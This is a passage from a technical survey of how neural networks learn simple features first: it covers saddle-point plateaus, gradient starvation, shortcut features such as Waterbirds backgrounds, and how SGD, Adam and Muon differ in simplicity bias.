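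A single layer trained on the same data shows no such order. Its weights follow dσ/dt = s − σ, so every component reaches 95% of its final value at t = 3.0, whatever its strength. The stages therefore come from multiplying two small layers together. A component's strength determines when the two-layer network learns it, unlike a wave's amplitude under a fixed kernel.

### Plateaus and saddle points

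In this example the loss starts at 50.5, drops to 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops to zero. The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Training starts close to the saddle point at u = v = 0, where changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

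The network passes close to another saddle point each time it finishes learning a component. Each layer's gradient is the remaining error multiplied by the other layer's weights, which are still close to zero in the directions left to learn, so the gradient is small and the loss plateaus. The network leaves the plateau when its weights in the next strongest direction have grown large enough to reduce the error noticeably.

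Attention layers can show the same pattern. Dragutinović and colleagues analyze a simplified attention layer that lacks the usual softmax and has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Gradient descent activates one attention head at a time. Each head's output depends on a product of three small factors instead of two, so making the starting weights ten times smaller makes a plateau ten times longer. In the two-layer network, the same change only adds a fixed amount to the plateau's length.

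For nonlinear networks, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, relate training time to the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new input variables the network has to discover at once. The function x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has a leap of 1, because each term adds one variable to those before it. The product x_1x_2x_3 alone, which is a parity when the inputs are +1 or −1, has a leap of 3. For d inputs, they conjecture that SGD needs on the order of d² steps when the leap is 1 or 2, and d to the power of the leap when it is larger. With 100 inputs, that means about ten thousand steps for the sum and a million for the product. They prove a version of this for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, and show that a two-layer network finds the relevant variables in sequence as training moves from one saddle point to the next. A complex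 function can therefore be fairly quick to learn if the network can learn simpler parts of it first.

### Linear rules first

Whether ordinary classifiers also begin with something simple is an empirical question. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the correct label. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the number that F adds for someone who already knows L. The difference,

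μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD on binary classification tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on an artificial task whose class boundary undulates around a flat surface. Until a network did as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's information about the labels (μ was close to I(F;Y)). When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information at the end of this phase. A random classifier as informative about the labels as the linear one would have explained 31%, since two fairly accurate classifiers often agree just by being right. Several linear classifiers did equally well on this task, and the researchers picked the one that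 best matched the network, which probably raised the 80% somewhat.

The network then improved beyond the linear classifier, but μ stayed about the same, even once the network had fitted every training label. So the network kept what it had learned first and added to it. This helps explain why a network can memorize noise and still predict well. But if the linear rule relies on a shortcut, such as the background colour in Waterbirds, the network could keep relying on it as training continues.

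These results concern the network's outputs on typical inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the decision boundary may be very irregular even in the first phase.

### Averages before finer statistics

One can also describe the stages by what the network uses in the data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the crudest, they drew each class from a multivariate normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images. It preserves the average brightness of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, and nothing else. The other two came from image generators of increasing quality. They trained the same network, ResNet18, from the same starting weights on each set and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images:

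| Training images | Same test accuracy as with real images for about |
|---|---|
| Normal distributions with the right means and covariances | 50 steps |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | 2,000 steps |

For the first 50 steps, nothing beyond means and covariances affected the accuracy. Two networks with the same accuracy can still give different answers, so the match does not prove that the networks had learned the same function. But the order of learning was the same in a range of convolutional networks and image transformers, including some already trained on ImageNet.

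Refinetti and colleagues show where the order comes from using a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. When the weights are close to zero, the neuron's output is nearly the same for every input, and the gradient depends only on the difference between the two class averages. As the weights grow, the covariances also affect the gradient, and the boundary tilts to allow for the spread of each class. Statistics that involve four inputs at a time affect the gradient later and tilt the boundary further. The function keeps the same simple form throughout, with a straight-line boundary, while the statistics that determine it become more complex.

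The two-layer linear network starts from the same statistic, the average product of label and input. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the classes are equally common, this is half the difference between the class averages. Gradient descent can therefore start learning a cue that shifts a class average, such as blue water behind most waterbirds, from the first step. The outline of a beak hardly changes the average because it may appear anywhere in the picture.

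### Networks that stop at a simple solution

In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the simple phase ended and the network went on to fit every label. With enough data, some ReLU networks never fit every label. When the starting weights are very small, each hidden unit's weight vector rotates towards one of a few directions that the data determine before its length changes much. Units that point the same way respond to the same examples, receive similar corrections and keep moving together, so a network with thousands of units can behave like one with only a few.

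Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, studied this process on labels that were a linear function of the inputs plus noise. With enough examples, only two nearly opposite directions remain. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network then settles close to the ordinary least-squares fit, however wide it is and however long it trains. In their experiments with five inputs, networks with fewer than about 3,000 training examples fitted every noisy label and had a much higher test loss. With more examples, the networks no longer fitted the noise, and their test loss was close to the lowest possible. With ten inputs the threshold was around 25,000, consistent with the prediction that it grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

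Early stopping is unnecessary here because the units no longer point in enough different directions to fit individual errors. With little data, many more directions attract units, so the network keeps enough variety to memorize. The proof relies on a linear target and rather artificial assumptions about the inputs. The experiments relaxed some of these, and a target made of five ReLU units gave similar results. However, the loss of directions is specific to ReLU and does not occur with smooth activation functions. The data threshold is also high, at about 600 examples per input even in the smallest case.

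A network whose units point in only a few directions has fewer features to use when conditions change. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that units also align with a few directions in classification tasks, including those where no straight boundary separates the classes. They analyze data in four clusters, where opposite clusters share a label. Assuming that a network of four units converges as it did in their simulations, they show that the bias grows stronger late in training, as the units in the dominant directions outgrow the others.

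They therefore expected features from the middle of training to transfer better than those from the end. To test this, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to an MNIST digit, a design introduced by Shah and colleagues. Each class of photograph always came with the same digit in the training set, but the digits in the test set were random. At intervals during training, they fitted a linear classifier, known as a probe, to the outputs of the last hidden layer to recognize the photographs in the test set. The probe's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Between epochs 64 and 256, it fell by 8.1 percentage points.

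The probe's accuracy fell only when its training included a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, its accuracy did not fall, but its weights became about 50 times as large. The information about the photographs was still there, but its signals were so much fainter than those for the digit that the probe needed large weights to amplify them. Stopping training earlier would keep such signals usable, though it may reduce accuracy when conditions stay the same.

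### Adam and richer boundaries

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the network first learns whatever produces large gradients. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so a weight with small but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. In the simplest version, sign descent, all weights move by the same amount, and the sign of each weight's gradient determines the direction.

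Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent and Adam on points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the left cluster in a wedge. Gradient descent learned a vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate. This agrees with the order that Refinetti and colleagues found, because the high and low clusters balance out, so the class averages differ only horizontally. Adam learned a bent boundary that used both coordinates.

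Vasudeva and colleagues prove this difference for gradient descent and sign descent with unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit ends up pointing horizontally. Sign descent gives the smaller vertical part of a unit's gradient the same weight as the horizontal part, so many units end up pointing diagonally. In experiments with ordinary training, the boundaries looked much like those in the theory, but Adam was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate, so a clear difference in what two networks learn can make almost no difference to ordinary test accuracy.

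The difference matters more when the easy feature is a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2, with a small corner patch that was red for one class and green for the other. When they swapped the colours, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. They also trained deeper networks to tell cars from trucks in pictures with a 0 or a 1 above the vehicle, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Both are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so Adam did not stop the network from relying on the digit. But refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam, so the network trained with Adam had learned more about the vehicles than its original predictions showed.

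Adam did not remove the early preference for a shortcut either. In a task with 50 input bits, the true rule depended on eight of them, and another bit matched the label 90% of the time. Networks learned to use that single bit early under both optimizers. With Adam they soon relied on it less and learned the true rule, while with SGD they kept relying on it.

On standard benchmarks the advantage varied widely. These are the accuracies on the worst group, with the variation between four runs:

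| Dataset and task | Shortcut | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | background | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | gender | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | negation words | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic group | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

The differences between SGD and Adam on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences on the two text datasets are large, but they may arise because SGD trained the models less well overall. SGD often trains transformers poorly, and on CivilComments its accuracy averaged over all groups was also 11 points lower than Adam's. Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for Adam but only one per dataset for SGD. The benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence for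 a difference in simplicity bias than the controlled tests.

### Muon and equal speeds

Muon evens out the speed of learning more than Adam does. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of components with different strengths, and sets all the strengths to about 1 before each step. Muon often trains faster than Adam, and DeepSeek used it to train its DeepSeek-V4 language model.

For the theory, Dragutinović and colleagues use a simplified Muon that sets the strengths to exactly 1 and leaves out momentum, the averaging of successive gradients. In the two-layer linear network, u and v then grow at a constant rate of 1, regardless of the error, until their product reaches s. Starting from near zero, the product is

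σ(t) = t² until it reaches s

so a component of strength s takes a time of √s. All components grow together, and the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to go. For strengths 10 and 1, the times to reach 95% are:

| Network and optimizer | Strength 10 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, gradient descent | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 0.72 | 6.1 |
| Two layers, simplified Muon | 3.1 | 1.0 |

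Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since the optimizers use different step sizes. Simplified Muon is fast because it never lingers near the saddle points. It also skips the stage at which the network has learned only the strong component.

### A digit and a pixel

To see how this affects shortcut learning, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD and with Muon, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong class.

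With SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for much longer than with Muon. At the end of training, when the digit and pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Probes could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned the two features but weighted them differently.

SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on plain digits when the pixel was dim, but Muon did when it was bright. Brightening the pixel makes its signal larger, which in the linear theory means a stronger component, without making it more informative about the label. SGD favours whichever feature is stronger, which helps when that feature is the digit but hurts when it is the pixel. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

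The pixel is the simpler feature at any brightness by Shah and colleagues' measure, because a linear rule can classify perfectly from the pixel, while classifying by digit shape requires a more complex boundary. But SGD preferred the digit when the pixel was dim, so the order in which gradient descent learns features depends on the size of the signal as well as the complexity of the rule.

### Shared structure

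Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether learning everything at once prevents a network from finding a rule shared by several tasks. Their routing task has seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source encodes the same four items in its own way, and the correct answer for an item is the same at every output. Each source and output has its own linear layer, and a single shared hidden layer connects them. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 possible source-output pairs.

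Both optimizers fitted these 14 pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the other 35, while the network trained with simplified Muon mostly failed on them. The shared layer had about four significant components in the SGD network, one for each item, and many more in the Muon network. Under SGD, the gradients from all the trained pairs add up to strengthen a representation that every pair can use, so it grows faster than any solution that serves a single pair. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by making both kinds of solution grow at the same speed.

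A two-layer transformer showed a similar contrast. It learned to continue sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size, and the training set included steps of 2 but not of −2. When trained with SGD, the network continued sequences with steps of −2 almost as well as those with steps of 2, but when trained with Muon or Adam it did not. The SGD-trained network lost this ability when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to the cross-entropy loss, normalized the layers, added the usual fully connected layers or made the attention heads smaller. Practical language models use the first three of these, so the result is weak evidence that they would find more general rules with SGD, which is in any case unstable at large scale.

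### Why the verdicts differ

Vasudeva and colleagues present Adam's richer features as a protection against shortcuts, while Dragutinović and colleagues present the loss of simplicity bias as a drawback. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Adam's clear advantages were on strong shortcuts, such as a coloured patch or a large digit next to a photograph. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same advantage for Muon once the shortcut pixel was bright enough. SGD did better only when the shortcut was weak, a case Vasudeva and colleagues did not examine.

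In the linear example, suppose the core feature has strength 10 and the shortcut has strength 1. Gradient descent spends a long stretch of training having learned only the core feature, and a network stopped during that stretch would withstand a shift. If the strengths are swapped, it spends the same stretch having learned only the shortcut. In either case, simplified Muon has learned both features to the same degree at t = 1, so it avoids relying on the shortcut alone but also loses the chance to stop with only the core feature learned.

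The tasks also differ in whether learning more features helps. The bent boundary between the clusters depends on both coordinates, so a network does better by using both. The routing task has a single underlying rule, and the additional components that simplified Muon learns memorize particular pairs. Vasudeva and colleagues say that either richer or simpler features may be preferable, depending on the problem.

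It is hard to use the choice of optimizer as a remedy, because one would need to know in advance whether the core feature or the shortcut is stronger. Even the better optimizer may help only briefly. Dragutinović and colleagues compared peak accuracies on images without the pixel, but someone with only the original training data could not tell when accuracy peaked.

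## How the simplest feature suppresses the others

A network that learns one feature first could still learn others later, as the networks Nakkiran and colleagues studied did when they improved on their early linear rule. The order of learning therefore does not fully explain why a network would rely on only one feature. The usual explanation is gradient starvation. Once a network confidently classifies its training examples using one feature, the loss is low and little gradient remains for learning the others.

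### The fading pull of a well-classified example

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the network's output f(x) be its answer. The product m = y·f(x) is the example's margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger the more confident the network is. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope has the size

1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor scales the example's entire contribution to the gradient, so it measures how strongly the example influences the weights. It is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and about 0.007 at m = 5. One example that the network gets confidently wrong, with m = −5, has as much influence as 148 examples at m = 5.

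Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a class in which every example contains feature A and a fraction λ also contains feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Under strong assumptions, including starting weights that already separate the classes, they prove an upper limit on the network's confidence when only B is present. If λ is 0.1 and training stops when A alone gives 99% confidence, B alone gives at most 61%. Training until A alone gives 99.99% raises that limit only to 72%. Much of the gap comes from B's rarity, because a feature present in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the corrections. The logistic factor widens the gap, because the examples that contain B also contain A and are the ones the network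 classifies most confidently.

Competition matters even when neither feature is rare. Suppose both appear in every example, and a single layer of weights learns A ten times as fast as B because A's signal is larger. If a and b are their contributions to the margin, then

da/dt = 10 / (1 + e^(a+b)), db/dt = 1 / (1 + e^(a+b))

When the margin reaches 5, A contributes 4.55 of it and B only 0.45. In the same time, a model trained on B alone would have reached a margin of 2.5. With A present, training would have to run nearly six billion times as long for B to contribute 2.5.

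On an input with only B, the model would still answer correctly, with 61% confidence, but it follows A whenever the two features disagree. Extra layers worsen the imbalance. If each feature has its own path through two layers, its contribution also grows in proportion to its current size, so when both contributions start at 0.0001, B contributes only about 0.003 by the time the margin reaches 5. Gradient starvation comes close to extreme simplicity bias only when combined with this kind of growth.

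### A slight shift in the data

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of two-dimensional points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, with a margin of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was close to zero, but its boundary ran very near the points.

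Longer training did not restore the curve, and neither did a penalty on large weights, dropout (which switches off random units during training), other architectures or the Adam optimizer. Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam did bend their boundary around clusters that a straight line could separate, but Adam's failure here shows that their result does not always hold.

In their theoretical analysis, Pezeshki and colleagues assume lazy training with a small penalty on large weights, and two features that are coupled because they occur in the same examples. They prove that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's response to the weaker one even at the end of training, so the effect is more than a delay. The proof relies on an approximation of the training dynamics and covers only two weakly coupled features.

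They also conjecture that networks trained with a squared loss are more robust because that loss does not cause starvation. This is true under their definition of starvation, which splits the data into independent directions. But in the example with features A and B, a squared loss would also leave B with one eleventh of the output, because it also stops correcting an example once the output is right. The shape of the logistic loss is therefore only part of the cause. Any loss that can be minimized using one feature puts little pressure on the network to learn a redundant one.

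Suppressing the other features can be useful when the dominant feature still predicts the label in new data, because it keeps the network from fitting accidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to read the arrows, and training then doesn't push it to learn chess, even though the positions contain all the information it would need.

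Tachet des Combes and colleagues created a similar situation with photographs by brightening every dog and darkening every cat in the training set. Their network correctly classified all the test pictures that had been altered the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The photographs still contained all the usual signs of a cat or a dog. The researchers attribute the failure to the lower frequency of those signs, but brightness was also a large and simple signal, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of frequency, size and simplicity.

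A test on coloured digits is less informative. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on images in which the colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time. When they tested it on images with the relation reversed, accuracy fell to 23.7%. A network trained on grey versions reached 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, and a learner with no preference for simplicity would have relied on it too.

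### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues studied the choice between equally predictive features by building inputs from independent parts, each of which determines the label alone. Most of their artificial inputs are lists of 50 numbers. In a linear feature, positive numbers belong to one class and negative numbers to the other. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces; a 7-slab feature needs six. A random rotation then mixes the numbers so that no feature corresponds to a single number in the list.

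After training, they shuffled either the simplest feature or all the others, and measured how well the network's outputs still ranked one class above the other. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Simplest feature | Other features | Score with the simplest shuffled | Score with all others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 49 5-slab features | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab | 49 7-slab features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
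| MNIST digit | CIFAR-10 photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the complex features did not even change the networks' confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way on the artificial data. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the one linear feature when the data also contained 249 complex features. Lack of capacity or data cannot explain this, because the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

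Changing the activation function, adding dropout, using Adam, or making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller had no effect. The exception was a network that started from weights already trained to use 7-slab features. When a linear feature became available, this network began to use it but still relied partly on the slabs. Networks that started halfway between those weights and random ones ended up using only the linear feature. Which feature a network learns first therefore affects the outcome, as gradient starvation would predict.

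The last row of the table comes from pictures with an MNIST digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached about 100% accuracy without using the photograph. The photograph is only a slightly weaker predictor than the digit, since it allows 95.4% accuracy on its own. A network that used both would have stayed well above chance when the digits were shuffled. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result. The networks may still have encoded something about the photograph, since the probes of Tsoy and Konstantinov recovered some information about it from a network trained on similar pictures.

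The artificial datasets put the complex features at an unusual disadvantage. A slab feature has the same average in both classes, and Shah and colleagues also chose the bands so that 5-slab and 7-slab features have the same variance in both. Refinetti and colleagues found that networks use averages and covariances at the start of training, and these statistics don't reveal how such features differ between the classes. A natural feature such as the shape of a bird would usually shift the averages at least a little. The stacked pictures do not have this artificial symmetry, but they pair a difficult distinction between vehicles with a bright digit that is always in the same half of the image.

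### When the simple feature is less reliable

Preferring the simpler of two perfect predictors doesn't reduce accuracy on data like the training data. To test whether the preference persists when it does, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative in a tenth of the examples. A classifier that used only the linear feature and guessed on that tenth would get 95% accuracy overall, while each of the 49 7-slab features still allowed 100%.

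Six fully connected networks, each trained on 40,000 examples with the best of 180 combinations of settings, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Simplicity bias therefore hurt accuracy even without a distribution shift.

Gradient starvation alone does not predict this result. The linear feature is uninformative on a tenth of the examples, so it cannot make the network confident about them, and they keep producing large gradients. But there are only about 4,000 of them, and the networks' training accuracy, mostly above 99%, shows that they memorized most of the cases that the linear feature got wrong. Starvation may have contributed by shrinking the gradients from the other 36,000 examples, from which the networks could have learned the bands. Shah and colleagues did not test this, and they do not rule out that some version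 of SGD could find the better solution.

### A head start in the first few steps

Shah and colleagues also prove a result for a smaller problem with d inputs. One input, the linear one, equals the label. Another is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 in one class and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, in the other. The remaining d − 2 inputs are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training adjusts only the weights into that layer. With at least on the order of d² examples, a few large training steps produce a network that classifies almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear input are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input.

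The gradient from every example pushes a unit's linear weight in the same direction, so that weight grows steadily. For the slab weight, the gradients from examples at +1 and at −1 almost cancel. The remainder is proportional to the slab weight itself, which starts close to zero, so the slab weight hardly changes.

The theorem establishes that the simple feature gets a head start, but this is not gradient starvation. The proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), under which an example has full weight in the gradient until its margin m reaches 1, and none after that. Every margin stays below 1 during the steps that the proof covers, so every example still has full weight. The proof stops when the margins are close to 1. Beyond that point, the examples would stop contributing to the gradient, and the slab feature would have little chance to catch up.

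### Small perturbations, ensembles and adversarial training

Ignoring the complex features also makes a network easier to fool with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to flip the network's answer. When a classifier averages over d equally good features, an attacker has to alter many of them at once, and the length of the necessary change grows like √d. If the classifier uses only one feature, a change of fixed length is enough, however many other features the input contains.

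Shah and colleagues confirmed this on their own datasets by searching for universal perturbations, single changes that flip a network's answers on many inputs. More than 99% of each perturbation fell on the simplest feature, which in the stacked pictures was the digit. On the artificial data, networks of different designs were vulnerable to essentially the same change. Perturbations of ordinary image classifiers also tend to transfer from one network to another, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simple features could be the reason. This remains a conjecture, because adversarial vulnerability has other possible explanations, such as too little training data and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

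Ensembles, which average the answers of several independently trained networks, are a standard way to make networks more reliable, but they did not solve the problem on these datasets. When all the features were equally simple and data were scarce, single networks reached about 75% accuracy, and an ensemble of ten added about 20 percentage points because different starting weights had led the networks to different features. When one linear feature was simpler but uninformative in half the examples, single networks again reached 75%, and ensembles did no better because all their members relied on that same feature and made the same mistakes.

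Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed inputs. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand perturbations of length up to 0.62, while one that used only the 5-slab features could withstand up to 0.30. Adversarial training made wide networks rely on several 5-slab features and withstand perturbations of 0.25, but they still did not use the more complex 7-slab features. Training perturbations of 0.30 or more would have forced them to, but training failed at that size and accuracy stayed at 50%.

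### Dependence on a few directions

Shah and colleagues could shuffle a feature because they had built it into the data, but in ordinary photographs it is unclear what to shuffle. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by looking for a few directions in the input space that determine the network's answer. They take the part of one input that lies along these directions and combine it with the remaining part of another input. If the network gives the same answer for the mixture as for the first input, it depends only on those directions. They call this simplicity bias if a new network can also classify accurately using only the remaining part.

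Their theorem covers a broad family of datasets in which the features are independent once the label is known. One feature separates the classes with a linear boundary, and at least one other needs a more complex boundary. The network is infinitely wide, has one hidden layer, and is free to form new internal features as it trains with logistic loss in very small steps. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature, however many complex features there are.

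The theorem describes the result of unlimited training, so the simplest feature has more than a head start. A boundary that runs close to the data is consistent with earlier theory, which showed that such training converges to the classifier with the largest margin, because that theory measures the margin relative to the size of the weights. A straight boundary needs only two kinds of hidden unit, so it produces large outputs from small weights, even if a bent boundary would lie further from the points. The theorem requires the linear feature to be at least as large as the gaps between the bands of the others, so it does not apply to a faint shortcut.

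In their experiments, Morwani and colleagues used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They trained only a small network with 100 hidden units on top. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after replacing everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
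| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Digits stacked on photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% |

New networks trained on the remaining directions were also quite accurate, so the original networks had left useful information unused. The original networks' outputs still depended partly on those directions, since replacing them changed the outputs by 25 to 39% on average even where the predicted class stayed the same.

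These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they may seem. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, whatever it has learned. The ResNet-50 had already turned the pictures into features that a nearly linear rule can separate, so it is unsurprising that the small networks depended on few directions. A single direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space can also combine a bird's shape with its background. The experiment therefore shows that the small networks computed simple functions of their inputs, but not that they relied on a single recognizable property of the pictures.

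### A linear shortcut beside an XOR

All the proofs so far leave out part of ordinary training, such as the second layer, finite width or changes in the kernel. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze a two-layer ReLU network of finite width, starting from random initialization and training both layers with SGD on the logistic loss. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two values, which depends on whether they differ. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The other values are noise.

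Neither of the first two values alone gives any information about the label, so a linear rule can use only the shortcut. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that, without a shortcut, SGD learns XOR from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this many examples is not enough when the shortcut is present. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to 0% on examples where it doesn't.

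Training goes through three phases. In the first few steps, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The part of the unit that responds to XOR can grow exponentially too, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. At this stage the shortcut is ahead but does not yet suppress XOR.

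Suppression begins in the last and longest phase, for two reasons. First, the network is now confident on most examples, so they contribute smaller gradients, as in gradient starvation. Second, the shortcut now determines when each unit is active. No linear function computes XOR, so a unit can contribute to it only if the first two values affect whether the unit switches on. Once the shortcut weight is much larger than the others, only the third value affects this, and the unit responds linearly to all the other values. The XOR component then stays close to its tiny starting size for the rest of the period the theorem covers.

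### What the exceptions do

The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so that exceptions become ever rarer as the inputs get longer. This condition matters because the exceptions oppose the shortcut. If the shortcut contributes a margin of γ to ordinary examples, it contributes −γ to the exceptions, and its growth rate is proportional to

(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) − λ / (1 + e^(−γ))

The first term is the pull of the ordinary examples, which weakens as the network becomes more confident in the shortcut. The second is the pull of the exceptions, which strengthens as the network becomes more confidently wrong about them. The shortcut stops growing when the two balance, at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), where the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the fraction of examples the shortcut classifies correctly. With 5% exceptions, γ is 2.9 and the confidence is 95%.

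At this balance the two groups cancel as far as the shortcut is concerned, but both still pull towards XOR, with a combined strength of 2λ(1 − λ). LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealized single unit in this state, and find that its XOR component grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ until it overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR component starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times:

| Share of exceptions | Combined pull towards XOR | Time until XOR overtakes (steps × learning rate) |
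|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 571 |

In this idealized case, the shortcut delays learning of the core feature but does not permanently prevent it. How long the delay lasts depends on how rare the exceptions are. The calculation leaves out interactions between units, and no proof yet covers them.

Simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units agree with the general picture. When exceptions were common enough, the shortcut weights grew too large and then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, with some units specialized in XOR and others still responding to the shortcut. GuanWen Qiu and co-workers had observed the same separation in experiments in 2024.

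Extreme simplicity bias should therefore be most likely when a shortcut has few or no exceptions, as in most of Shah and colleagues' datasets. The Waterbirds results partly support this. Networks did worse on mismatched pictures when the training set contained no exceptions, but even then they did not rely on the background alone.

The simulations probably overstate how much the exceptions help in practice. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new examples at every step, so their network cannot memorize them, and the exceptions keep affecting its weights until it learns XOR. A network that repeatedly sees the same 56 waterbirds on land can memorize them instead. Their effect on the weights then shrinks too, whether or not the network has learned to recognize the bird.

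## Ease of extraction, predictive value and amount of data

A shortcut usually differs from the core feature in several ways. It may fill more of the input, need a simpler rule and have more exceptions. To find out which differences matter, researchers have built datasets in which they can change one at a time. Networks in these experiments often rely on a feature that is easier to extract instead of one that is more reliable, but changing the amount of training data can reverse this.

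In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen found that networks sometimes favoured an easier feature over a harder one that predicted the label better. Trained networks tended to use the features that had been easy to read from them before training. Training weakened the unused features, though many remained partly readable.

### Two features with separate controls

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, set predictivity and availability independently. Each of their examples has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred at μ for one class and at −μ for the other. The best guess from either number alone is its sign, so μ sets the predictivity: 1.28 gives 90% and 1.04 gives 85%. The network receives only a list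 of 100 values,

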